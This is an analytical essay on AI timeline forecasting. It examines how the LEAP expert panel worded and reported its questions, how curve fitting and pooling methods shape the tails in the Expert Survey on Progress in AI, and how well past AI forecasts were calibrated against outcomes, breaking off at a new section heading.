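The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys experts about AI through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). One question describes slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person around eight hours. It can make a three-minute song that listeners rate as highly as a major label's. Its novels still need heavy human rewriting. Household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help, and scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from human-run laboratories.

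Yarrow (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that this is far too much progress for the slowest option. A respondent who expects AI to stagnate has no matching option. Yarrow worried more that the scale could anchor people, because respondents who see this much progress labelled "slow" might infer that more is normal. She would have made the slowest scenario one with little or no progress. She also pointed out that Metaculus forecasters didn't expect comparable household robots until mid-2032, though whether the robots are comparable depends on how one reads the two descriptions.

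Connacher, who co-wrote the LEAP report, replied on the forum but was not speaking officially for the Institute. He said the question asked for the "best matching" scenario, so "slow" also covers anything slower, and the instructions told panellists to judge the overall picture because some abilities might advance faster than others. He thought the panel could understand this. He also said that more scenarios would have made the survey longer, which lowers the quality of answers, and that other questions in it covered a fuller range of outcomes. He added that some people had complained of the opposite problem, thinking that the slow scenario had already happened.

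That last point weakens Yarrow's claim that the floor was obviously too high, because informed readers of the same paragraph disagreed about whether it described the present or something close to human-level AI. The question is still unclear, though, because two panellists who differ that much over what "slow" means can give the same answer and expect very different worlds.

Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the Institute, argued that the answers were reassuring. The average for the slow scenario was only 28%, he reasoned, so most panellists can't have thought it a very high bar. Yarrow replied that nobody can rule out an effect of wording by looking at the answers to a single version. She is right, because in the AI Impacts survey the HLMI answers alone gave no reason to expect the FAOL ones. Her suspicion of anchoring remains untested for the same reason.

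The second dispute was about what the 28% measured. The Institute had reported 28% as the chance of slow progress and 23% as the chance of rapid progress. But the question was what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, so the panellists had forecast shares of votes.

Yarrow illustrates the problem with a volcano. Suppose survey respondents have to estimate what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull, in Iceland, has erupted since the survey. One respondent thinks an eruption is 51% likely. The experts will almost all agree about whether it happened, so she might answer 100%, the most likely percentage. If she averages over the possible outcomes, she should answer about 51%. Only the second answer reveals her probability, and the question's wording doesn't specify which to give.

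When the vote may be split, the average vote share a panellist expects doesn't determine the probability they give to "rapid" winning a majority. One panellist might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", while another sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both expect an average share of 23%, but the first gives "rapid" no chance of a majority and the second gives it a 23% chance. A single vote share is a point estimate, so it hides the uncertainty that a set of percentiles would show.

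Connacher defended the format on the grounds that nobody can objectively settle which scenario has come true, but the Institute can count votes in 2030 and so reward panellists for accurate forecasts. A commenter on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a later post by the forum writer titotal, added that researchers often ask people what others will say in order to get more honest answers. These are good reasons for asking about votes, but they don't make it safe to report the answers as probabilities. One of the panel's forecasters admitted in the discussion that he had misdescribed the question while defending the result, and he took this as a sign that the question was too confusing to be useful.

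Connacher agreed early on that the report should restore the words "best matching". In December 2025, after titotal took up the argument about votes, the Institute went further and rewrote the result. The report now says the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The three scenarios did not change. The Institute could test whether they anchor forecasters by giving a random half of the panel a fourth option in which AI barely improves by 2030. If the votes forecast for "slow" and the new option added up to about 28%, leaving out the fourth option would have had little effect. A much higher total would mean that the original list had inflated the panel's forecasts of AI progress.

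## What do curve fitting and averaging do to the tails?

Each respondent to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI gives three numbers for a milestone. AI Impacts fits a smooth probability curve to each person's answers, then averages these curves to produce the ones in the published charts. The fitting can badly distort one person's tails while barely changing the group's. The choice of averaging method matters far more, because one reasonable method can give an interval twice as wide as another from the same answers.

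### Three answers and two parameters

Suppose the invented forecaster takes the survey in 2026 and gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 2 years, 50% within 6 and 90% within 19. The team behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* would fit a gamma distribution to those answers. Its cumulative curve is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

where t is the number of years from now and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve end at 100%. Only two numbers are adjustable: k sets the curve's shape and θ stretches it.

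A gamma curve has only two parameters, k and θ. Changing θ multiplies the time to every percentile by the same factor, so the ratio between two percentiles depends only on k. The forecaster's median is three times as far away as her 10th percentile, which requires a k of about 2.1. With that k, the 90th percentile is always about 2.25 times as far away as the median, which in her case is 13.5 years. The curve therefore reaches 90% in 2039 instead of 2045.

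Some sets of answers already lie close to a gamma curve. The survey's median fixed-probability answers for HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 for 50% and 50 for 90%. A gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90% after a little over 52 years.

Adamczewski thinks the raw answers may be better for one question in one wording. But the survey team needs whole curves to combine the fixed-year and fixed-probability groups. Comparing survey rounds also requires curves, because "within 20 years" refers to a different calendar year in each round.

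A gamma curve always climbs to 100%, so it can't represent a chance that HLMI never arrives. When respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", the survey team entered 100 million years. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years and 50% within 60, and answers "never" for 90%. The best-fitting gamma curve follows her first two answers and passes 99% within 250 years, even though her answers imply at least a 10% chance that HLMI never arrives. The team reports that its results didn't depend on which huge number it entered, as we'd expect if that answer doesn't affect the curves.

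### Why the fit gives up the outer answers

If no gamma curve passes through all three points, the survey team has to decide which errors count most. It minimised the squared error in probability,

L = Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability a respondent gave for a date and p̂ᵢ is the fitted curve's probability for the same date. For the invented forecaster, this produces a tolerable compromise. The curve gives roughly 13%, 47% and 94% at her three dates, so the chance of HLMI arriving after 2045 drops from 10% to about 6%.

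The compromise breaks down when someone's answers are further from a gamma shape. Adamczewski found that the worst fits matched two answers well and missed the third badly, and the third was always the 10% or 90% answer. Squared error penalizes such a miss only lightly. If the curve has reached 100% at a date for which the respondent said 90%, the penalty is only 0.1² = 0.01, and the same is true if it is still at 0% where she said 10%. A miss at the median can add up to 0.25. Once the curve is nearly flat at 100%, moving it by a few years hardly changes the penalty, so minimizing the squared error does little to correct the miss.

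These low-penalty errors all make a tail thinner. Errors in the other direction have larger penalties. For example, a curve at 60% where the respondent said 90% has a penalty of 0.09.

In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The fit cut her 10% chance of a longer wait to 0.02% and multiplied her odds of arrival within 150 years by 777. Measured by squared error, this change is no worse than moving a 50% answer to 60%.

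He recommends the log loss instead:

L = −Σ [pᵢ log p̂ᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − p̂ᵢ)]

If the respondent said 90% and the curve approaches 100%, the second term of the loss grows without limit, which restricts how far the fit can move from her answer. Relative to the lowest possible loss at each point, fitting 99.98% to an answer of 90% adds about 26 times as much loss as fitting 60% to an answer of 50%.

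Adamczewski judges that squared error produces extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data. He also tried flexible curves he designed to pass through all three answers exactly. Neither change had much effect on the group's curve, and switching to other standard distributions didn't either. He admits he doesn't fully understand why, given how bad some of the individual fits are.

Most fits were acceptable, and averaging limits the effect of the bad ones. If bad fits raise the probability at some date from 90% to 100% for 15% of respondents, the group's average at that date rises by only 1.5 percentage points. Respondents also disagree so much that the group's tails probably depend more on the differences between people than on any one person's tails, and fitting mostly preserves those differences.

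### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

Suppose two forecasters both have bell curves with a standard deviation of 5 years, one centred on 2030 and the other on 2050. How should we combine them?

A linear pool averages their probabilities at each date. If Fᵢ is forecaster i's cumulative curve and there are n forecasters, the pool is

F(t) = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(t)

The 2050 forecaster assigns almost no probability to the early years, so the pooled forecast reaches 10% when the 2030 forecaster reaches 20%, in about 2026. By the same reasoning, the pooled forecast reaches 90% in about 2054.

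Percentile averaging takes the mean of the two forecasts' dates at each probability. Their 10th percentiles are about 2024 and 2044, which average to 2034, and their 90th percentiles average to 2046.

| | Linear pool | Percentile averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2040 | 2040 |
| 80% interval | 2026 to 2054 | 2034 to 2046 |
| Chance of arrival between 2035 and 2045 | 16% | 68% |

Neither forecaster gives the decade from 2035 to 2045 more than a 16% chance, but averaging their percentiles makes it by far the most likely decade. Both would therefore reject the forecast that is supposed to combine their views.

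Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, points out that the width of a percentile-averaged interval doesn't depend on how far apart the experts are. If the later forecaster had centred her curve on 2150 instead of 2050, the combined interval would still be about 13 years wide. In a linear pool, the variance is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the experts' centres. With the original centre of 2050, that is 25 + 100 = 125, for a standard deviation of about 11 years.

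Percentile averaging also works badly when some dates are very late. Müller and Bostrom let respondents choose any year up to 5000. The median 10%, 50% and 90% dates were 2022, 2040 and 2075, but the means were 2036, 2081 and 2183. In a group of 100, one person answering 5000 instead of 2075 moves the mean by about 29 years. In the AI Impacts survey, where some answers ran to millions of years, Adamczewski found the mean of the years unusable. A respondent whose curve levels off below 90% has no 90% date to average, but a linear pool can still include her.

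He also considered taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme probabilities. If two people give 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5%, while this method gives about 3.2%. If the lower answer is 0.1% instead, the ordinary average is still about 5.1%, but the odds method gives 1.0%. That sensitivity is attractive if the person who said 0.1% has grounds for it, but less so if she is overconfident. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary average when one doesn't know which expert to trust. The odds method fails for this survey in any case, because many of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100% at a given date, and a single zero can pull the whole group to zero.

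### When is the wider forecast right?

A linear pool can make up for individual forecasters' overprecision, but it adds the same width even when they are perfectly calibrated. To see when the extra width helps, suppose many forecasters give bell curves with standard deviation s. Each forecaster's median is off by an error that the whole group shares, with standard deviation c, plus an error of her own, with standard deviation d. The shared error might come from studying the same charts.

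In a large group, the forecasters' own errors cancel out and the shared error remains, so a calibrated group forecast should have standard deviation c. Percentile averaging gives s, and the linear pool gives √(s² + d²). A calibrated individual has to allow for both kinds of error, so their s would be √(c² + d²).

The table shows the width of the group's 80% interval in years if the shared error has a standard deviation of 12 years.

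| The forecasters | Proper width | Linear pool | Percentile averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, own errors of 8 years | 31 | 42 | 37 |
| Half as wide as they should be, own errors of 8 years | 31 | 28 | 18 |
| Half as wide as they should be, own errors of 4 years | 31 | 19 | 16 |

When forecasters are calibrated, both methods produce distributions that are too wide. When forecasters are overprecise, the linear pool may have nearly the right width, because their disagreement happens to make up for the uncertainty they left out. But disagreement reveals only the errors that forecasters don't share. If they have read each other's forecasts and moved closer together, as in the last row, the pool is also much too narrow.

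*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) credits Hora (2004) with proving that a linear pool of two different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies this research to forecasts of when an event will happen, and explains that such a pool is too spread out. Percentile averaging doesn't always solve this. In an example with three forecasters in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), the average squared error of the combined forecast is about 2.8, but percentile averaging implies an average of 3.5 and the linear pool implies about 4.2.

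Tests on real forecasts give mixed results. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, used growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Percentile averaging did better than the linear pool, even in cases where the linear pool was already overconfident. Width alone can't explain this, and they suggest that the shape of the percentile average can make up for its being narrower.

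Cooke found the opposite in 49 studies in which 530 experts gave percentiles for quantities in their own fields, including test questions with known answers. He used those questions to check, at the 5% level, whether each combined forecast was calibrated. Percentile averaging failed in 28 studies and the linear pool in 2. A perfectly calibrated method would fail in two or three by chance, so chance is unlikely to explain the 28 failures. Passing is not strong evidence of good calibration, because most studies had fewer than twenty test questions.

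Much of this result comes from overprecision that the linear pool offset. Only 26% of the experts passed the same test on their own. Cooke also warns that picking particular studies can lead to very different conclusions. In two of his 49 studies, the experts' ranges looked similar, but percentile averaging did well in one and disastrously in the other because of where the true values fell, which nobody could have known in advance.

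In *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, Taylor and Meng (2023) review studies that compared the two methods. Studies of electricity prices differed on which method was better, and a study of wave heights found little difference. Taylor and Meng conclude that the choice should depend on past data for the same kind of forecast, and they propose a compromise between the two methods that forecasters can tune to such data. Hardly any such data exist for long-range AI milestones.

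If AI researchers are as overprecise as experts in other fields, the linear pool is the safer choice for the tails. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* gives another reason to prefer it here: percentile averaging treats the differences between forecasts as sampling error and cancels them out. That makes little sense when the differences come from rival theories.

Still, a pool can have wide tails even if everyone in it has narrow ones. In the example above, each forecaster's own 80% interval is 13 years wide and the pool's is 28. In the AI Impacts survey, some of the extra width comes from question wording rather than differences of opinion, because the pool mixes fixed-year and fixed-probability questions, whose answers differ by a factor of about two. There is no reason to expect that this widens the published tails by the right amount.

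### Median pooling

Adamczewski uses a third method, which takes the median probability at each date instead of the mean. Taking the median date at each probability gives the same curve, so nobody has to choose between the two directions. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora et al., 2013) proves this equivalence under certain conditions. It doesn't hold for two forecasters, because their median is their mean, but this exception is negligible in a large survey.

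Taking the median can narrow a forecast sharply. If a third forecaster, centred on 2036, joins the two centred on 2030 and 2050, with the same standard deviation of 5 years, her probability is the middle one at every date. The median pool is then exactly her curve, with an 80% interval from about 2030 to 2042. The linear pool of all three has an 80% interval from 2027 to 2053.

Hora and colleagues found that median pooling is better calibrated than the mean when experts are independent and individually well calibrated. AI researchers are not independent, and they may well be overprecise, so this result gives little support for pooling their forecasts with the median.

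The table compares Adamczewski's preferred curve with the curves he gets from the earlier method, which uses gamma curves and a linear pool. He gets 2110 as the earlier method's 50% date for FAOL, whereas the original paper has 2116.

| Milestone and method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, linear pool | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, linear pool | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median pool | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

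The combined forecast covers two questions with very different answers, yet its 20% and 80% dates are only 55 years apart. In the linear pools, those dates are 79 years apart for HLMI and 792 for FAOL. The combined forecast's 50% date is later than HLMI's 2047, and much of that difference comes from including FAOL. The narrower range comes from median pooling, which gave a more concentrated forecast than the mean in every case Adamczewski plotted. His more flexible curves contributed very little.

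The year 2843 shows what taking the median discards. Opinion on FAOL is so polarised that for 2080 and 2100 most of the fitted probabilities are close to either 0% or 100%. For 2500, a majority are nearly certain FAOL will have arrived, but a sizeable minority still give it a low probability. If a fifth of respondents think a milestone will take thousands of years, a linear pool can't rise above about 80% before then, but a median pool can reach 100%, because it would be the same if those people had said 2200.

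Median pooling throws away the minority's late tail. This is an improvement if they misread the question or typed in careless numbers, but not if they have a real reason to expect centuries of delay. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that median pooling is an improvement and calls the mean a reasonable option. He chose the median only because it gives the same result in both directions.

### What the median year leaves out

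People who cite the survey often leave out the curve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, summarises the survey's timelines by the 50% date for HLMI. Portfolio does much the same for all four rounds, describing a horizon that shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, from 2061 to 2047, but the 10% date moved two years later, from 2025 to 2027. Someone preparing for an early arrival would have had no reason to hurry based on the 10% date, despite the headlines about the median.

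The median also hides the choice of pooling method, since both methods give 2040 for the forecasters centred on 2030 and 2050.

The published chart can also mislead. The narrow band around its HLMI curve shows how precisely the survey has measured the *average* respondent's view, but a casual reader could take it for the range of expert opinion. The band shrinks as more people take part, even if they disagree as much as ever. Adamczewski calculates that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart. He instead shades the middle half of the curves, which for automation by 2048 runs from a 1% chance to a 60% chance.

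He urges people to quote at least two dates, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is much better than quoting a single year, but both dates depend on median pooling and on treating HLMI and FAOL as the same event. With the earlier method and HLMI alone, the dates would be 2031 and 2110.

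## How have forecasts fared where the AI outcome is known?

AI progress has surprised forecasters several times, usually by being faster than they expected. Such a surprise shows that a forecast was centred too late, but checking whether it was also too narrow requires its outer percentiles, which few forecasting exercises have published. Among those that have, one forecasting website's intervals for AI questions were far too narrow, while the intervals in a survey about 2025 contained the outcome almost as often as they should have.

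### Thirty-two tasks from 2016

The 2016 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked researchers how many years it would take for AI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do each of 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry. Levermore (2023) took the median answer to each question and judged which tasks AI systems had publicly done by February 2023, six and a half years later. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year, so he compared these outcomes with the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey.

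| Chance the researchers gave | Tasks | Done |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The centre of the researchers' forecasts was about right. By Levermore's estimate, they expected AI to have done about nine tasks, and it had done ten. He also computed their Brier score, the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored about 0.27 if all their dates had been 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if they had been 1.5 times closer.

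The early tail may have been a little thin. For thirteen of the tasks, the forecast was a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within ten. A smooth curve through those points reaches about 13% after 5.5 years, so AI should have done one or two of the thirteen by then. It had done four, including transcribing speech as well as humans and making a video from a photograph. Even if the tasks were unrelated, calibrated forecasters would see four or more done about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence at most.

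The late tail was almost untested, because only one 90% date had passed by Levermore's reckoning. That date was for winning the World Series of Poker, and AI had met it. The next one due, at six years, was for winning at the video game Angry Birds, which AI still couldn't do.

Scott Alexander also compared the survey with events, in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, and called the overall forecast "just right". But he says AI began writing high-school essays in 2022, whereas Levermore counts the essay task, which required high marks, as not yet done. Levermore's 90% interval for the number of completed tasks is 7 to 15, so part of the uncertainty is about what happened, as well as what the researchers expected.

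A reader commenting on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the forum version of Levermore's analysis, thought the good result was luck. The reader said that experts in the next version of the survey put several tasks five years away that ChatGPT did within months, and at least one that AI could already do. This is a fair reason not to assume that forecasts will be well centred in one survey because they were in the previous one.

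### A jump in mathematics scores

It takes a long time to check both tails of a forecast about when AI will reach a milestone. A forecast of the best score on a given day can be checked at both tails on that day, and it also implies a forecast about dates. For example, if a forecaster gives AI less than a 5% chance of scoring above 50% by June 2022, and AI does so, then AI reached 50% before the forecaster's 5th percentile date for that score.

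In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) as of 30 June in each of the next four years. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) evaluates the first year's forecasts.

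The forecasters' point estimate for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 12.7%. The best score at the time was 6.9%, and by 30 June 2022 it had risen to 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far upper tail of the group's distribution. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on recognising images altered to fool the system, but they had given both of those results a reasonable amount of probability.

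The MATH forecast's median of 13% was clearly too low, and its upper tail was probably too short. A reader pointed out that on Lambada, a language benchmark, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first results. A forecaster who had looked at how quickly scores rise on new benchmarks might have kept the same median and still given 50% a real chance. The result was also very sensitive to the deadline, because the 50.3% score came out on the day the question closed.

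Some of the narrowness came from Hypermind's form, which limited how spread out a forecast could be on some questions. Eli Lifland, who took part and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote in his notes, "Why is the max SD so low???" He thought there was a 40% chance that, without the limit, his 90% interval would have contained the MMLU result. On MATH, he would probably have given more weight to high scores with a more flexible form, but he was 90% sure that the actual result of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile.

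Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, about $2,500 to forecast AI's score on MATH for 2026, using a form with no such limit. The score AI reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their distribution for 2026.

Some forecasters did better the following year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecast distributions for June 2023. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. The Metaculus community did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters again missed MMLU by a wide margin, but their MATH distribution contained the result even though it was narrower than Steinhardt's.

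A participant suspected that Hypermind's site gave forecasters an anchor by plotting current scores next to the question, and he would "bet" that this pulled uninformed people's forecasts down. Such an anchor would shift the forecasts rather than narrow their spread. The limit on the form at least partly explains the narrow spread.

### Experts and superforecasters from 2022 to 2025

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which it asked a larger group about some of the same benchmarks. The 169 participants included experts in relevant fields and superforecasters, people with top results in earlier forecasting competitions. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group assigned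 to four AI outcomes.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these are the probabilities of progress at least that fast, an outcome given less than 10% falls outside an 80% interval. On that reading, three of the four outcomes fell outside the superforecasters' intervals and one fell outside the experts'. Progress was faster than both groups' median forecasts in all four cases, as we would expect if the forecasts were centred too low.

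In Steinhardt's comparison of expert and superforecaster predictions on MATH and MMLU, the experts' intervals were narrower, measured from the median to the 95th percentile, yet the experts looked better by 2023 because their forecasts were centred higher. In their first round, the superforecasters put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%. They seem not to have known of the 50.3% result that had just come out, and AI passed 55% by June 2023, a year early. Steinhardt describes this as a failure to predict one paper. A modestly wider interval would still have been too low.

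The tournament's forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The AI questions alone suggest that these forecasters should expect faster progress, but no single shift fixes errors in both directions, so the full results suggest that they should also widen their intervals.

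Individual forecasters did no better than an algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. Even the group's median showed no sign of beating the algorithm.

### Misses on both sides at Metaculus

The clearest evidence of narrow intervals in AI forecasts comes from Metaculus, the forecasting website. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* covers 16 questions with numerical answers that had clear implications for how fast or how safely AI was developing. Its author, Charles Dillon, used the community's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious.

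Only two of the sixteen outcomes fell within the community's 50% intervals, when about eight should have. If the questions were unrelated, a calibrated group would do this badly about once in 500 tries. The intervals were too narrow, but they were centred about right on average, since eight outcomes were on the faster or less safe side of the forecast and eight on the slower or safer side. On a bell curve, a 50% interval that contains the outcome one time in eight is about a quarter as wide as it should be. With only sixteen questions, though, the true hit rate could plausibly be as high as 38%, which would make the intervals about three-quarters of the proper width.

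Both hits were on questions about how many papers researchers would publish on a topic in a year, where extending the trend probably gives a nearly correct answer. The other questions could be affected by events outside AI research. In one case, bitcoin mining drove up the price of graphics chips, and the answer was far from what forecasters expected.

Metaculus later reviewed a larger set of its AI questions, 88 of which asked for a value or a date. It scored forecasts by averaging the squared gaps between the forecast's cumulative probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The community scored 0.096, while an even spread of probability over the allowed range would have scored 0.172. The forecasts were therefore informative, but they may still have been poorly calibrated, since a sharp forecast with tails that are too thin can easily beat an even spread.

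The site also publishes a forecast that gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result towards more extreme probabilities. It scored 0.103 on the 88 questions, slightly worse than the plain community forecast. Peter Mühlbacher, who worked on the review, explained in the comments that the community's worst forecasts on these AI questions were overconfident and that the push towards extremes made them more so. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the adjusted forecast did better than the plain one. The adjustment may therefore improve single probabilities but worsen the tails of a distribution.

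None of this identifies anchoring as the cause, because neither analysis compared people who stated a best guess first with people who didn't.

### Intervals that held in 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that the survey drew 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most had a little experience in AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Respondents could add an 80% interval to their answers, and on each question roughly a third to two-fifths of those who answered gave a valid interval.

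Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports how many of those intervals contained the truth.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software fixes) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
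| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

Over all seven questions about 77% of the intervals held, and the medians missed in both directions. This is far better than the 36% that finance chiefs managed for the stock market. If the seven questions count as independent, the standard error is about four percentage points, so the result is consistent with good calibration. (Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publication, and the 86% may refer to the lower figure.)

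A possible reason is that benchmark scores have a maximum, so a forecaster who expects a score of about 80% can underestimate it by at most 20 points. On the five benchmarks, 81% of the intervals contained the outcome, compared with 65% on the two questions without a nearby ceiling, revenue and public concern. A date for HLMI has no ceiling either, so those two questions are probably the better guide to how HLMI forecasts will fare.

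The people who gave an interval may have been more careful than those who didn't, and they were forecasting only a year ahead. Economists were well calibrated at short range too, but became overconfident as the horizon lengthened.

The FrontierMath forecasts are less reassuring than their near-perfect median would imply. When the outcome lands in the middle of everyone's forecasts, forecasters have no shared error, and well over 80% of calibrated intervals should normally contain it, but only 77% of the survey's intervals did. The near-perfect median also came from mixing two groups with opposite errors. Halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a model with a much higher score on the test. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards.

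The revenue question roughly tests the effect of a supplied anchor. The survey gave respondents a figure of $4.7 billion a year for the companies' combined revenue, but part of that figure dated from August 2024. By the end of that year, the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI reasons that many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the newer figure. Raising the median forecast in proportion to the newer figure gives about $22 billion. The outdated figure therefore accounts for between a fifth and two-fifths of the shortfall, and the rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold.

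Even that fraction may not be anchoring in the psychologists' sense. Someone who multiplies a wrong starting figure by a sensible growth rate has adjusted enough, and her error comes from the bad data she was given. On SWE-Bench Verified, some respondents also started from an outdated low score, but the median forecast was still too high.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third in the survey, writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she expected far too little revenue and somewhat too much progress on benchmarks. The group also underestimated revenue, but whereas Cotra overestimated benchmark progress, the group's medians were too low on four of the five benchmarks.

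### The newest forecasts

The most recent cases come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems, reaching the 2030 median about five years early.

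A commenter noted that the set contained only fifteen problems, so a score of 33% means solving five. The four best models before GPT-5.2 had solved one each. A model with a true success rate of 14% would still solve five or more about one time in twenty, and because the question counts the best score by any model, a lucky high score becomes more likely as more models are tested. A careful forecaster would have allowed for this with a longer upper tail. The Institute's summary gives only medians for 2026, so it is unclear whether the panel did. The experts' central forecast was too low, but the miss is not evidence about whether their ranges were too narrow.

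Indirect evidence suggests that panellists' intervals are too narrow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes the project, attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to each person's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between people. If these are shares of the variance, each forecaster's stated variance is typically about as large as the variance between forecasters. But disagreement reflects only the errors that differ from person to person, and a calibrated forecaster's variance must also cover the errors the panel shares. The intervals are therefore wide enough only if the panel has no shared error, and LiveCodeBench Pro suggests that it has some. If the shared error were as large as the individual error, the intervals should be about 1.4 times as wide. This argument assumes that the shares are similar on most questions, which may not be true.

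In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest task that an AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median expert forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* was 3.4 hours. By 8 May METR, the organisation that tests AI systems on this measure, had already measured a model at 3 hours 6 minutes, which is 91% of the median forecast, with almost eight months left in the year. The median will very likely prove too low, but that wouldn't show whether the experts' tails were too narrow.

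Cotra reports a similar experience in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). On 14 January, when the best model could do five-hour software tasks about half the time, she forecast how skilled AI would be at software by the end of 2026. A month later, she already thought her forecast was much too conservative.

Results for 2026 so far can only reveal forecasts that were too low. A best score can only rise, so a forecast for December can turn out too low as early as May but can't turn out too high until December. Counting only settled milestones creates this bias, and scoring every question at the end of the year will remove it. The survey in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a repeat of the AI Digest exercise, will then provide another set of outcomes.

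Another LEAP question has the same problem. In February 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, by 2028. AI had probably matched them by mid-2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the forecast was about beating superforecasters, not matching them, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the Institute's short summary misrepresents the full report. It is too early to say that AI reached this milestone ahead of the forecast.

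### Milestones that came late

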